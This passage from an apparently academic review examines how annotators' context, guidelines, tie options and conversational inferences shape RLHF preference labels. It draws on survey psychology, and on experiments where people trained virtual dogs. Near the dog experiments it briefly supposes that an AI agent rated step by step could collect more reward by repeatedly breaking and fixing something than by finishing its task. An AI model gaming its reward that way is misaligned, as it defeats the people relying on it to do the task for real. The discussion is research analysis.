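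Some of these changes may come from the procedure rather than the context. Judges who saw the context also had to check each answer against every listed need before giving an overall verdict, and that check alone could draw their attention away from style. For human judges, then, the evidence that context changes the reasons for a choice is stronger than the evidence that it changes the choice itself.

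### The guess comes back later

Users will go on typing questions without saying why they ask. A reward model trained on labels with context must therefore guess the context when it scores an answer for such a user. Pitis and colleagues split its error into two parts. Let $\Delta_c$ be the true difference in value between two answers in the asker's real context $c$, let $\hat\Delta_c$ be the model's estimate for that context, and let $\hat c$ be the context it guesses. Then

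$$|\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_{\hat c}| \le |\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_c| + |\hat\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_{\hat c}|.$$

The first term on the right is the error the model would make if it were told who was asking, and the second is the error from guessing wrong. Suppose a programmer asks about Paris. The true difference is −2, and the model would estimate −1.8 for a programmer and +1 for a traveller. If it guesses a traveller, its error is 3, of which 0.2 comes from the first term and 2.8 from the second. More comparisons would mostly reduce the first term, which is the smaller one here. Pitis and colleagues therefore suggest paying annotators to write down likely contexts and training a model to infer them.

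This works only if reward models use the context they are given, and sometimes they don't. Pitis and colleagues told several models that good responses should be nonsensical and that ratings should be random. A reward model with seven billion parameters still agreed with the original human labels on 67% of pairs from Chatbot Arena, when random ratings would have agreed on 50%. After they trained it on pairs that GPT-4 had written so that changing the context changed which answer was better, its agreement under the same instruction fell to 54%. The training also raised its accuracy on unseen pairs of the same kind from 75% to 96% when it was given a short description of the asker's situation. The researchers designed these pairs to be easy to judge once the context was known, so real questions would probably be harder.

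### Defining what the buttons mean

Developers can also state the standard that annotators should apply. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, published the guidelines for a dataset that the chip company NVIDIA built with annotators from a vendor. Annotators had to put following instructions first, then correctness, then formatting, then clarity. The guidelines defined three strengths of preference:

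- Slightly better: the difference is minor or a matter of taste, and the answers are equal in correctness and in following instructions.
- Better: one answer is clearly better but the other is still appropriate, for instance because both are correct and one is clearer.
- Much better: the difference is significant, for instance because only one answer is correct.

Annotators could not record a tie, though they could mark both answers as invalid. If two answers seemed otherwise equal, they had to prefer the shorter one.

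These definitions let a learner draw conclusions that would otherwise depend on a theory of the annotator. Under the guidelines, "slightly better" means that both answers are equally correct. A slight preference for the longer answer means that the annotator saw some other advantage in it, since the tie-break would otherwise have favoured the shorter one. The learner needs to assume only that annotators follow the rules, not that they are trying to teach.

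The guidelines largely favour the shorter of the two equally correct answers about Paris. They penalise irrelevant extra information, so an annotator who thinks the date and landmark are irrelevant, or make no difference, should choose "Paris." An annotator who thinks a traveller would like those details can still choose the longer answer.

The guidelines illustrate "slightly better" with a long, well-formatted account of photosynthesis that beats a shorter one, partly because it has "additional facts". Their example of "better" also credits the winner with additional information. An annotator might reasonably learn from these examples that longer is usually better, regardless of the tie-break.

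The guidelines also did not produce close agreement. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement among the original labels was 0.489. It rose to 0.878 after Wang and colleagues kept only the three most similar labels for each pair and removed pairs whose labels were too far apart or averaged out to a tie. Without a group that worked from vaguer instructions, we can't tell how much the guidelines helped.

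Such rules can't resolve some disagreements. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined 100 disputed pairs from the related HelpSteer2 dataset and 100 from MultiPref. In some pairs, the two answers followed different but equally valid interpretations of the prompt. Annotators also disagreed about whether a model should have refused and about which format was better, which a rule favouring better formatting can't settle.

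Because there was no tie button, a few annotators wrote in the comment box that the answers were equally good. Wang and colleagues excluded comments that named no winner from their collection of justifications, so a model trained on that collection would not learn from those comments.

### Teaching people how the learner will read them

A developer can teach annotators the formula that a learner uses to interpret their choices. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), with people who compared short paths taken by a vehicle on a grid.

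In one of the paper's illustrations, the vehicle loses 1 point for each move, gains 1 for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its goal. Suppose the goal is six moves away. On path A the vehicle drives three squares in the wrong direction and collects two coins. On path B it drives three squares towards the goal and collects none. Path A has the higher total so far, −1 compared with −3, so a learning algorithm built on the assumption that people judge by totals predicts that they will choose A 88% of the time.

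People may instead judge how good the driving was. After path A the best possible final score is 40, while driving straight to the goal would have earned 44, so path A wasted 4 points and path B wasted none. A learner built on the assumption that people judge by wasted points (regret) predicts that they will choose B 98% of the time. If people judge this way but the learner is built to assume that they compare the paths' totals, it will infer from their choice of B that coins are bad, because coins are the only difference between the totals.

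Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught all participants the points and then tried to move their choices towards one formula or the other:

| Change to the task | Moved choices towards totals? | Moved choices towards wasted points? |
|---|---|---|
| The screen showed each path's total or wasted points | Yes | Yes |
| Participants learned to calculate them | Yes | Yes |
| Participants learned in one game and labelled in another | Yes | No |
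| Only the wording of the question changed | Slightly | Not significantly |

Showing participants the figures worked well, but a developer who can do that already knows the rewards and doesn't need to learn them. Training is practical, though the researchers suspect that learning to calculate wasted points and then learning a new game tired people out. The rewards learned from participants' choices usually improved as well. The exception was training people to judge by totals in the same game, which made the learned rewards worse even though people's choices fitted the formula better. Each group in the training and wording experiments had only nine or ten people.

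Rewording the question is the easiest change to make, but its effects are the hardest to control. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved people slightly towards judging by total points, as intended. In a version of the game with tunnels that led to random places, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make people consider both the points collected and where the vehicle ended up. The question's only significant effect was to move people towards judging by wasted points, which a different question was meant to do.

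The formulas are mostly the same for labels on single answers, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues acknowledge. They expect their method to be more useful when people compare long sequences of actions, such as an AI agent's work.

### Asking about one feature at a time

People receive rules and training before they give the first label, but a learner that exchanges messages with them between labels can also respond to what it has and hasn't learned. In Merker and colleagues' system, a person first demonstrates a task, such as carrying a cup of coffee across a cluttered table. The robot works out which features the demonstrations conveyed well, such as the distance from a laptop, and which they conveyed badly, such as the distance from a person. A language model identifies features that are probably irrelevant.

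The robot keeps its beliefs about the well-taught features, discards those about the badly taught ones and assumes that the irrelevant ones barely matter. It then picks the pairs of movements from which it will learn the most. Before each choice, it can display an explanation, naming the features it is uncertain about and asking the person to focus on them.

The explanation also changes how the robot interprets the answer. If $d_l$ is the difference between movements A and B on feature $l$, and $w_l$ is the weight of that feature, the chance that the person prefers A is

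$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_l \beta_l\, w_l\, d_l\Big).$$

The robot sets $\beta_l$ to a positive constant for the features named in its request and to 0 for all others. This is a relation inference, since the robot treats the choice as relevant only to those features. But the person has read the request, so the robot doesn't have to guess what they thought the choice was about.

In simulations, the revised beliefs helped a lot when there were few questions. The learned rewards scored on average 13.0% higher than those of a standard method after five questions, and 11.3% higher after ten. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions in a task with two badly taught features. These gains came without any explanations, because better starting beliefs led to better questions.

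Adding explanations to the simulations helped less. When one feature was badly taught, performance peaked early and then declined. The robot can't use answers about the distance from a person to learn how to balance that distance against the well-taught features. Similarly, if an annotator were told to consider only length, the labels would show which length they liked but not how much accuracy they would give up for it.

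Real people benefited more than simulated ones, perhaps because the simulated people weighed every feature correctly without help, which real people find difficult. In a study of 12 participants, the revised beliefs and the explanations each improved the learned rewards significantly, and combining them helped more. Participants also found the choices easier and the workload lower when they had explanations. However, they did not feel significantly better able to express what the robot needed to learn, and one said they would rather balance the features themselves. The researchers also gave the robot the correct list of badly taught features, an advantage it would not have in practice.

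### Showing teachers what the learner knows

An annotator who can't see what a learner already knows may waste effort teaching it again. Mirenzi and Admoni study this in a household where several people teach a robot to set the table. One person teaches it where the mug goes while another is away, and the second person returns and teaches it the same thing.

How far a teacher's picture of the learner is out of date can be measured in bits. Suppose the teacher thinks the learner is still considering eight equally likely arrangements, when it is down to two. The teacher is then $\log_2(8/2) = 2$ bits behind. A lesson that rules out six of the eight seems to the teacher to be worth 2 bits, but it teaches nothing if the learner has already ruled out those six. In general, if a lesson seems to the teacher to be worth $b^T$ bits and the teacher is $D$ bits behind, the lesson's real value $b$ satisfies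 $b \ge b^T - D$.

The remedy is an "understanding statement", in which the learner shows the teacher two arrangements and marks the one it believes is better. A simple statement summarises what the learner believes. A tailored statement corrects as much as possible of what the learner thinks the teacher has wrong about it. Tailoring resembles Grice's maxim of quantity, because the learner chooses what to convey based on what the teacher doesn't yet know.

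In simulations with four teachers taking turns, teachers who were always up to date needed about 0.8 rounds per feature to reach a set level of accuracy. Teachers who received no statements needed 1.1, and those who received tailored statements needed 0.95. Simple summaries helped with ten features but not with twenty or more.

Mirenzi and Admoni then had 101 people take turns with a simulated teacher whose lessons they could not see. The robot ended up with more accurate beliefs when it gave tailored statements than when it gave summaries or nothing. The differences were small (0.24 and 0.30 standard deviations), and part of the result was due to the simulated teacher. When the researchers counted only the improvement from people's own lessons, tailored statements were still better than no statements, but not significantly better than summaries.

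A developer could do something similar by showing annotators a pair of answers and marking the one that the reward model currently scores higher, so that they could spend time on its mistakes. But in the vehicle experiment, displaying a path's total changed people's choices even though nobody told them to use it. Seeing the reward model's ranking may influence annotators in the same way, and their labels would then confirm that ranking.

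### What better instructions cannot settle

Annotators have to interpret every instruction added to the task. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) observe in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. Repeating the question won't reveal these differences, because an annotator who always takes the word to mean "informative" will give consistent labels. A definition can narrow the range of interpretations, but annotators still have to decide what counts as "irrelevant" or "a minor difference".

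Detailed tasks also take time. With nine follow-up questions and two answers, a judge in the study by Malaviya and colleagues had to make about 18 checks before giving one verdict. Participants in the study by Peng and colleagues found questions about every feature more frustrating than a plain choice, while those in the study by Merker and colleagues found that an explanation reduced their workload. It seems to matter whether the addition gives people more or less to judge. Context is worth the extra time for questions like the one about Paris, where the asker's purpose reverses the verdict and more labels without context would not help. It adds little when one answer is wrong.

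A more serious worry is that the labels will reflect the designer's judgement instead of the annotators'. Suppose annotators find the two answers equally good in a fifth of pairs, and prefer the longer answer in 60% of the others. If they guess on the ties, the longer answer wins 58% of all comparisons. If a rule tells them to choose the shorter answer on ties, the longer one wins 48%. The rule reverses the overall preference for length without changing anyone's opinion of any answer. A developer may have good reasons for such a rule, and a published rule is at least easy to criticise, but the result is not evidence that people prefer short answers.

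Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that they change how people express preferences without changing what people value. Their experiment offers only limited support for this, because the researchers assigned the points and participants had no values of their own at stake. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that people often construct preferences on the spot, from whatever stands out in the situation. If so, a new question may help create the preference it records.

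Two sources of disagreement between annotators call for different responses. If annotators understood the question differently, the developer should improve it. If they have different values, the developer may need to represent both, and training everyone to give the same answer would hide the difference. To find out which it is, a developer could have annotators label some pairs under both the old and the new instructions, and ask about every label that changed. An annotator might explain that they had misunderstood "helpful", in which case the new wording has corrected a mistake. If they still prefer their original choice but the new instructions rule it out, the new label records the developer's preference.

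## What annotators infer from the task they are given

As well as following the instructions, annotators may infer what matters from details that nobody meant as instructions, such as which pairs they see and which buttons are missing. Survey researchers have long studied this habit in respondents. Schwarz (1993), in *Judgement in a Social Context*, explains it with Grice's maxims. People in a study assume that whatever the researcher presents is relevant and informative, because in ordinary conversation it would be.

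Survey respondents often can't ask what a question means, as listeners in conversation usually can, because researchers give everyone the same words so that they can compare the answers. Interviewers learn to answer requests for clarification with "Whatever it means to you", and someone who fills in a form alone has nobody to ask. Schwarz argues that respondents therefore rely on Grice's maxims even more than they would in conversation. *Cognition and communication* (1996) applies this argument to research methods more widely. An annotator comparing pairs of answers on a screen is in much the same position as these respondents.

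People who do this may be trying to understand the question rather than please the researcher. *The Informative Functions of Research Procedures* (Bless, Strack and Schwarz, 1992) distinguishes this from the older idea that participants guess the hypothesis and act to confirm it. Someone who is only trying to understand a question may misread it in a way that counts against the hypothesis. In one of the paper's examples, German students gave their opinion of an "educational contribution" that the researchers had left undefined. Students who had just answered a question about American tuition fees rated it 2.8 on an eight-point scale, while those asked about Swedish student grants rated it 4.7. They had used the previous question to work out what the term meant.

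### Scales and lists of options

Schwarz describes a survey in which 1,032 German adults rated their success in life on an eleven-point scale from "not at all successful" to "extremely successful". Half the scales ran from 0 to 10, and the other half from −5 to +5. On the first scale, 34% of people chose one of the lowest six points (0 to 5), compared with only 13% on the second (−5 to 0). Follow-up experiments showed that people took "not at all successful" to mean a lack of notable success when it appeared next to a 0, but failure when it appeared next to a −5.

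Answer options can also affect reports of plain facts. In another study, 132 people said how much television they watched each day. The share reporting more than two and a half hours was 16.2% when that was the highest option and the lowest was "up to half an hour", but 37.5% when the lowest option was "up to two and a half hours". Few people remember their viewing exactly, so they estimate, and they assume that the middle of the list is average. Those given the lower range also said that television was more important in their leisure time, apparently because their answers were near the top of the list.

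The quantity maxim affects what people leave out. Most people asked what they have done today would not mention taking a shower, but they would probably tick it on a list. Schwarz uses this example to explain the standard finding that open and closed questions get different answers. With an open question, people omit what they think the questioner takes for granted, but when they see the same item on a list, they can tell that the questioner wants to know about it. People also seldom report anything missing from a list, even if the list includes an "other" option.

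An annotator who explains a choice may not bother to write that the better answer was in the right language, or that it addressed the question at all. This is a problem for learners that treat unmentioned features as irrelevant. The method of Peng and colleagues would conclude that these features did not matter to the choice. A list of reasons to tick would recover the missing reasons, but annotators would then be less likely to report any that were not on the list.

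### Removing the assumption of relevance

If these effects depend on the assumption that the researcher is cooperating, they should shrink when people have a reason to drop it. Schwarz collects several experiments that tested this:

| What people judged | What the researchers told some of them | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a man was an engineer, given a description and the fact that 30% of the group were engineers | A computer had picked the sentences of the description at random | The average estimate fell from 76% to 40% |
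| How often they did something, using a list of frequencies | The list was being pretested, or came from a survey of the elderly | The options no longer affected the answers |
| Whether someone was an extrovert, after hearing the person asked how they would liven up a party | The questions came out of a fishbowl | People no longer took the question as evidence |
| What the author of an essay believed, when someone else had assigned the position | The information came from a random selection and might be irrelevant | People relied less on the essay |

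The second result is the closest to labelling because it concerns response options, but it comes from unpublished data. The fishbowl experiment concerned leading questions, not scales. The essay experiment has the most useful control. The warning made no difference when the essay writers had chosen their own positions, so it had not simply made people more cautious. It made them rely less on the essay only when the essay was weak evidence about its writer.

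Schwarz (2004), in *Errors of judgment and the logic of conversation*, concludes that judgement errors are "attenuated or eliminated" when people know that the usual norms don't apply. "Attenuated" fits the engineer experiment better, since the 40% estimate was still higher than the 30% of the group who were engineers.

### From questionnaires to pairs of answers

Applying this account to comparison labels takes several steps, and few of them have direct support from experiments on model answers:

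| Feature of the task | What annotators may infer | Evidence from labelling model answers |
|---|---|---|
| A pair that differs mainly in length | Length matters | None; extrapolated from psychology experiments |
| A list of criteria | Qualities not on the list matter less | Indirect; judges with a checklist cited style and length less often |
| One rating followed by an overall choice | The overall choice should cover everything else | None; extrapolated from surveys |
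| No tie button | There is a difference to find | Tie rates only; no test of removing the button |

For the pair itself, the inference can be written as a short calculation. Suppose an annotator thinks there is an even chance that the developer cares about length. They expect 60% of the pairs to differ mainly in length if the developer cares, and 20% if not. After one such pair, the annotator's belief that the developer cares is

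$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.6}{0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.2} = 0.75.$$

After a second pair that differs in length, the annotator's belief that length matters is 0.9. If the annotator knows that a computer chose the pairs without regard to length, such pairs are equally likely whether or not length matters, and the belief stays at 0.5. Even an annotator who is sure that length matters still has to guess whether the developer wants fuller answers or less padding. The relation inference alone therefore predicts that annotators will pay more attention to length, not that they will prefer longer answers.

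Lists of criteria may narrow what annotators consider, but some criteria also require them to make inferences. In its 2022 instructions for InstructGPT, OpenAI told annotators that a helpful answer follows the user's intention and answers the question the user meant to ask, even if they asked it wrong. Annotators must therefore infer what the user meant and how far beyond the user's words the developer wants them to go.

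The evidence for the third step comes from a survey in which Schwarz and two colleagues asked people how satisfied they were with their marriage and with life as a whole. The correlation between the answers was 0.32 when the general question came first and 0.67 when it came second. But it fell from 0.67 to 0.18 when the researchers introduced the pair as two questions about the respondent's life. People apparently thought they had already reported on their marriage and the second question was about the rest of their life. When three specific questions came before the general one, the introduction made no such difference (0.46 without it and 0.48 with it), probably because people took the last question as a request to sum up.

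If annotators reason in the same way, those who are asked which answer is more accurate and then which is better overall could leave accuracy out of the overall label. This would be less likely with Reflection AI's nine ratings, because an overall judgement after nine ratings looks like a summary.

Repeating a question can also change its meaning. In a classic test, an experimenter asks a child whether two equal rows of objects have the same number, spreads one row out and asks again. Only 13 of 80 children said the numbers were still the same. When a "naughty teddy bear" disturbed the row instead, 50 of the same 80 did. The children seem to have thought that an adult who moved the objects and repeated the question must be asking about something new, such as length. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating items to check whether annotators' preferences are stable. But an annotator who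 recognises a repeated pair may suspect that the first label was wrong and change it, which would look like an unstable preference.

### Ties

The instructions for the multilingual Aya model in *Aya Model* (2024) told annotators to use tie labels "sparingly, only if you really can't decide". An annotator could reasonably infer that most pairs have a winner. In one Chatbot Arena dataset, *TODO* (2024) counted ties in 29.4% of comparisons. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found a median tie rate of 11.4% across pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes, and more ties when the models were closely matched. These figures measure different things, but both suggest that people often see no clear winner.

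Without a tie button, annotators who see no difference in quality between two answers have to choose on some other ground. If they choose at random, their labels add noise but don't favour longer or shorter answers. If they infer from the missing button that there must be a difference worth finding, they will look for one, and length is easy to see. A developer could find out which happens by removing the button for a random half of annotators. Random choices would split evenly between longer and shorter answers on the pairs that the other half mostly call ties.

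The survey findings about "other" suggest that more HelpSteer2-Preference annotators may have seen ties than the few who reported them in the comment box.

Offering a tie also has a drawback. *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017) reports that researchers who use paired comparisons still disagree about whether to offer one. In its simulations, a "no preference" option made estimates more precise but made differences look smaller than they were, because the simulated observers chose it whenever a difference fell below a threshold.

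### Tests of task design

The best evidence that the design of a labelling task affects trained models comes from *Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023), which randomly assigned 917 people to five layouts for labelling the same 3,000 tweets. All read the same definitions of hate speech and offensive language. People who saw both categories on one screen labelled 26.8% of tweets as hate speech. Those who checked all their tweets for hate speech before going through them again for offensive language labelled 33.5% as hate speech.

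Kern and colleagues then trained a separate model on the labels from each layout. For offensive language, the predictions of the four models trained on two-step layouts agreed closely with one another (0.86 to 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement) but less with those of the model trained on single-screen labels (0.68 to 0.75). A developer who used only one layout would not have known that it affected the model.

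Question order also affected the labels. In an earlier study that Kern and colleagues describe, annotators labelled 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when that question came first and 39.3% when it came second. Someone who has just called a tweet offensive may think hate speech has to be something more. But Kern and colleagues also suggest that annotators may have been tired by the second round, and one screen takes fewer clicks than two. Their experiment shows that layout affects labels, but not that annotators' inferences are the reason.

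In the vehicle experiment by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, people's choices moved towards the figures shown on screen. Schwarz's account would also explain this shift, but the figures saved people some arithmetic, which may be another reason for it.

Tests on language models' answers and prompts are harder to interpret. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) lists framing and order effects among the problems of collecting preferences, but draws much of its evidence from recommender systems. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) reports that people chose the second of two answers almost exactly 50% of the time when the positions were random, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose it more than 60% of the time. The 50% figure is evidence about people only if they saw the answers in those positions, because shuffling the answers after they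 voted would produce the same figure even if they had favoured one side.

Ghafouri and colleagues compared the harmfulness ratings that the same person gave to two differently worded versions of a request. On a scale from 0 to 100, the two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of pairs. But nobody in this dataset rated the same wording twice, so some of the difference may be ordinary inconsistency.

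The study by Malaviya and colleagues comes closest to directly testing a list of criteria, but its judges received the checklist and extra information about the user together. Existing datasets are little help here. As *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out, they typically contain the prompt, the two answers and the label. An analyst usually can't tell from these whether earlier pairs or a missing button influenced the label.

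### Can any mistake be excused?

Explanations of this kind can be too generous. If an annotator prefers a wrong answer, someone can always suppose that they thought the question was about style. Lee (2006), in *Gricean Charity*, considers the objection that conversational norms can make almost any error look rational. Lee replies that a claim about how people understood a task needs evidence, and that the evidence sometimes shows they reasoned badly.

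Lee's main example is the Linda problem. People read that Linda is bright, outspoken and concerned about social justice, and judge how probable various statements about her are. Most say she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. A charitable explanation is that people take "probable" to mean "plausible", because the description would be irrelevant to a question about mathematical probability.

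Two researchers tested this by first asking people how well Linda's description fitted each category. This gave the description a purpose, so people no longer had to make it relevant to the question about probability. The share who made the error fell from 88% to 59%. Misunderstanding therefore seems to explain some of the errors, but most people still made one. In another study, many people said that Linda's job was irrelevant because both statements mentioned it. Lee considers this a reasoning mistake, however they understood the question.

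A developer could also ask annotators to say in their own words what they thought "better" meant. Lee warns that people have limited insight into their own inferences, so these reports are not enough by themselves. The developer should apply the same standard to labels it likes, since an annotator may have chosen a short, accurate answer only because the task seemed to call for brevity.

Lee also doubts that the maxims apply everywhere. Participants who know that psychologists often hide the purpose of a study may stop taking questions at face value. An annotator who expects attention checks might see an odd pair as a trap rather than a hint about what the developer wants.

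### An experiment with random pairs

No one seems to have published an experiment that removes the assumption of relevance when annotators compare model answers. The essay experiment could be adapted to do this. All annotators would label the same pairs and have a tie button. Half would receive the ordinary instructions. The other half would also read that a computer had paired the answers without regard to how they differed, and that some differences might not matter. This would be true in many labelling projects, because developers often sample both answers from a model.

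In most pairs, both answers would be correct and differ mainly in length. If annotators normally infer that a difference between the answers must matter, those who read the notice should mark more of these pairs as ties and mention length less often in their comments. The gap between the groups should also widen as annotators see more such pairs, because each pair strengthens the inference only for those who think someone chose it.

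The other pairs would each have one clearly wrong answer. The notice should not affect the labels on these pairs, just as the warning in the essay experiment did not affect judgements about freely chosen positions. If annotators who read the notice also made more mistakes on them, or worked much faster, they might have concluded that the task was unimportant.

The experiment would need to be fairly large. If the notice lowered the share of labels that favour the longer answer from 60% to 55%, each group would need about 1,530 independent labels to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. But labels from the same person tend to be alike. If each annotator labelled 50 of the length pairs, and the correlation between one person's labels was 0.05, each group would need about 5,300 labels, or 106 people.

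If the notice reduced the preference for longer answers, part of that preference would have come from the task, and a reward model trained on ordinary labels would be learning that part as if it reflected answer quality. If the notice had no effect, annotators might prefer longer answers for other reasons, or might already assume that the pairs are random. Asking them afterwards how they thought the pairs had been chosen would help separate these explanations.

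The wording of the notice would need a pilot test. Lee reports that when researchers presented the engineer question as a statistics problem, saying that a computer had picked the description at random had the opposite effect, and people again gave too little weight to the share of engineers. They presumably took "random" to mean "representative". An annotator who read that the pairs were "a random sample" might similarly conclude that they represented what users see, and that the differences between them were therefore worth judging.

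## Whether annotators mean to tell the learner anything

An annotator may infer a great deal about the task without intending the label to communicate anything. Reading labels pragmatically is justified only if annotators choose them for what they will teach the learner, and nobody seems to have directly tested whether people who compare model answers do this. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which people trained virtual dogs.

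### Rewards as signals

A dog can treat a biscuit as a reward and repeat whatever it did to get it, or take the biscuit as a sign that it did the right thing and work out from that what its owner wants. In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (2015), Ho, Littman and colleagues designed a task in which the right feedback depends on which of these the learner does.

The dog starts at the bottom left of a three-by-three grid and should reach a house at the top right by walking up the left side and along the top. The other four tiles are garden, which it should avoid. After each step, the participant responds on a scale from a mild electric shock (−1), through scolding, doing nothing and praise, to a few treats (+1).

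Suppose a teacher gives a dog +1 for every right step and −1 for every wrong one, and counts leaving the garden as right. A dog that treats the feedback as signs of which steps are right learns the route home. A dog that wants as much reward as possible walks a lap first. Walking straight home takes four steps, earns 4 points and ends the day. But the dog can also go up, up and right, then turn down through the garden and step back to the start. It gains 3 points on the path, loses 2 in the garden and gains 1 for leaving it, so the lap earns 2 points. In a day of ten steps, one lap followed by the walk home earns 6. If the day had no end, the dog would never have a reason to go home.

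A teacher who expected the dog to maximise rewards would avoid creating such loops, for instance by rewarding only its arrival at the house. In the first experiment, 39 people responded to 24 separate steps, each by a different dog, and 36 of them made the lap profitable, with an average gain of 1.20. Only one person's feedback suited a dog that maximises rewards. About nine in ten people said a dog would accept two scoldings for the sake of four praises, so they did not think that scolding would deter the dog.

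*People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) reports a later, longer set of experiments. In one, people used either physical rewards and punishments alone or words alone instead of the mixed scale, and nearly everyone still created loops (36 of 40 and 35 of 40). In others, people trained a single dog that improved regardless of their feedback. They gradually rewarded it less, and after seven perfect days the total reward for the lap was no longer significantly above zero, but they never stopped rewarding the correct steps along the way.

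The most informative experiments used programs that learned from the feedback, with 180 people in each of three versions. Some programs treated feedback as a sign of whether a step was correct, and people taught these the whole route. Other programs maximised rewards, and these learned to stay on the path but often kept collecting praise there instead of going into the house. People did not reduce the rewards in response, even though the researchers had told them that their bonus depended on how the dog later performed alone. The results were similar when the learner was a child instead of a dog. In *Punishment*, Sarin, Ho and colleagues add that people expect a punishment that communicates disapproval but takes nothing from the offender to work as well as one that imposes a loss.

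People who set out to teach use feedback to tell the learner something, and they keep doing so even when it visibly fails. This supports pragmatic reading less than it may seem to, because the programs that succeeded made only the literal inference that a rewarded step was correct, and drew no conclusions from what the teacher had left out. Ho and colleagues also point out that when a task is a single choice, such as pressing one lever, the feedback doesn't show whether the teacher is using it to tell the learner something. This applies to comparison labels, which are feedback on a single choice.

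The participants did not all use praise to mean the same thing. In the 2019 analysis of the first experiment, 15 people rewarded correct steps and punished wrong ones. Another 16 rewarded any step onto the path, including steps away from the house, though only five of them had left the house out when describing the task beforehand. The first group used praise to mean "correct", while the second apparently used it to mean "allowed". An annotator's top rating could likewise mean either that an answer is the best available or that nothing is wrong with it.

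A Bradley–Terry learner treats labels as evidence about quality, not as rewards to maximise. Maximising starts in the next step, when the language model is trained to get a high score. When a whole answer gets one score, the model can't collect reward repeatedly by looping. But if a developer had people rate every step of an AI agent's work and added up the ratings, the agent might get a higher total by repeatedly breaking and fixing something than by finishing the task.

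### The conditions for an implicature

Grice's inference from what a speaker leaves out requires a purpose shared by speaker and listener, an audience the speaker has in mind, and a choice among messages. The dog trainers met all three conditions, but paid annotators meet them only partly.

Annotators and developers both want to get the work done, but they may disagree about what a label is for. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, quotes OpenAI's instruction to its InstructGPT annotators to ensure that outputs are "helpful, truthful, and harmless". An annotator could follow this by applying company policy, their own standards or those of the wider community. Coyne calls the resulting mixture of labels "fragmentation" and suggests that it may partly explain why annotators so often disagree. A learner that assumes one common purpose would misread some labels in such a mixture.

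The dog trainers watched the dog respond, but an annotator usually sees no response from the learner, and the first people to look at the labels are the ones checking the work. *PATS* (2026) paid 120 teachers £9 an hour to compare tutoring dialogues and included a few pairs with an obvious winner to filter out inattentive workers. Coyne reports that OpenAI tended to reject candidates who agreed with its researchers less than 75% of the time. An annotator who thinks about an audience at all has good reason to think about these checkers and choose the label they would expect.

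Instructions can also narrow annotators' choice of messages by discouraging ties. The teachers in the *PATS* study had a "No Preference" button, but the instructions discouraged them from using it unless they really could not decide. In *Educators' Perceptions of Large Language Models as Tutors* (2025), annotators compared 30 pairs of dialogues on four qualities and could mark a tie only when absolutely necessary. The first five annotators in its results together marked five ties in 600 judgements.

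Discouraging ties takes away most of what a learner could infer from their absence. Suppose an annotator sees no difference in 30% of pairs. If they mark nine in ten of these as ties, then among the pairs where they name a winner, the share with no visible difference falls to

$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.1}{0.3 \times 0.1 + 0.7} \approx 4\%.$$

If the instructions make annotators reluctant, and they mark only one in twenty, the share is 29%, almost the same as before the learner saw the label. A learner that ignored the instructions would conclude that the annotator saw a difference worth reporting, and would be wrong more than a quarter of the time.

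Pooling feedback from several annotators adds a difficulty that conversation does not have. Each annotator may have meant something, but the pool is not a speaker and has no intention for the learner to recover. Suppose three annotators prefer the same answer, and the first mentions only its accuracy, the second only its clarity and the third only its tone. Two of the three left out each feature, so a learner that takes omission to mean irrelevance and goes by the majority will conclude that none of the features mattered, even though each one decided an annotator's choice.

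A developer could better meet these conditions by telling annotators that a model will learn from their comments and showing them what it learned. Otherwise, the developer has little reason to assume that a large enough share of annotators are trying to teach the model for pragmatic reading to be worthwhile. A label or a silence also has three ordinary explanations that involve no message.

### No preference to report

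Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions on which they have no opinion. When the same people answered the same political questions months apart, their answers were often only weakly related. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that annotators also give answers without having an opinion, partly because they want to be cooperative. This is awkward for a Gricean account of labels, because Grice relied on cooperation to give a speaker's silence a meaning, and here cooperation leads people to give answers that don't reflect an opinion.

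Ghafouri and colleagues sort responses into genuine preferences, "non-attitudes" from people who have no preference, "constructed preferences" formed on the spot, and "measurement artifacts" caused by confusion or misreading. To tell them apart, they suggest repeating an item later, rewording it, changing the order, and checking whether a person's answers are consistent across items that involve the same value.

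The researchers applied some of these checks to two datasets of ratings, including PRISM, in which people scored models' replies in conversation. In PRISM, they found 44 cases in which one person scored the same model's identical replies to the same prompt at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a real but unsettled opinion. When a model answered "Hello" with "Hi there! How can I help you today?", one person scored the reply 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another person gave 87 and then 54 to a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. A reader could find that answer either balanced or evasive.

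The proportions describe only cases already known to be inconsistent, not ratings in general. The classes are also the researchers' interpretation, since they inferred that a person had no preference mainly from how little there was to have a preference about.

In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various requests were. Ghafouri and colleagues compared ratings that the same person gave to similar requests, and 240 of 673 pairs differed by 15 points or more. That count overstates how inconsistent the annotators were, because most of the pairs involved requests that really did differ in harmfulness, and in about 106 of the 240 cases the annotator correctly rated the more harmful request higher.

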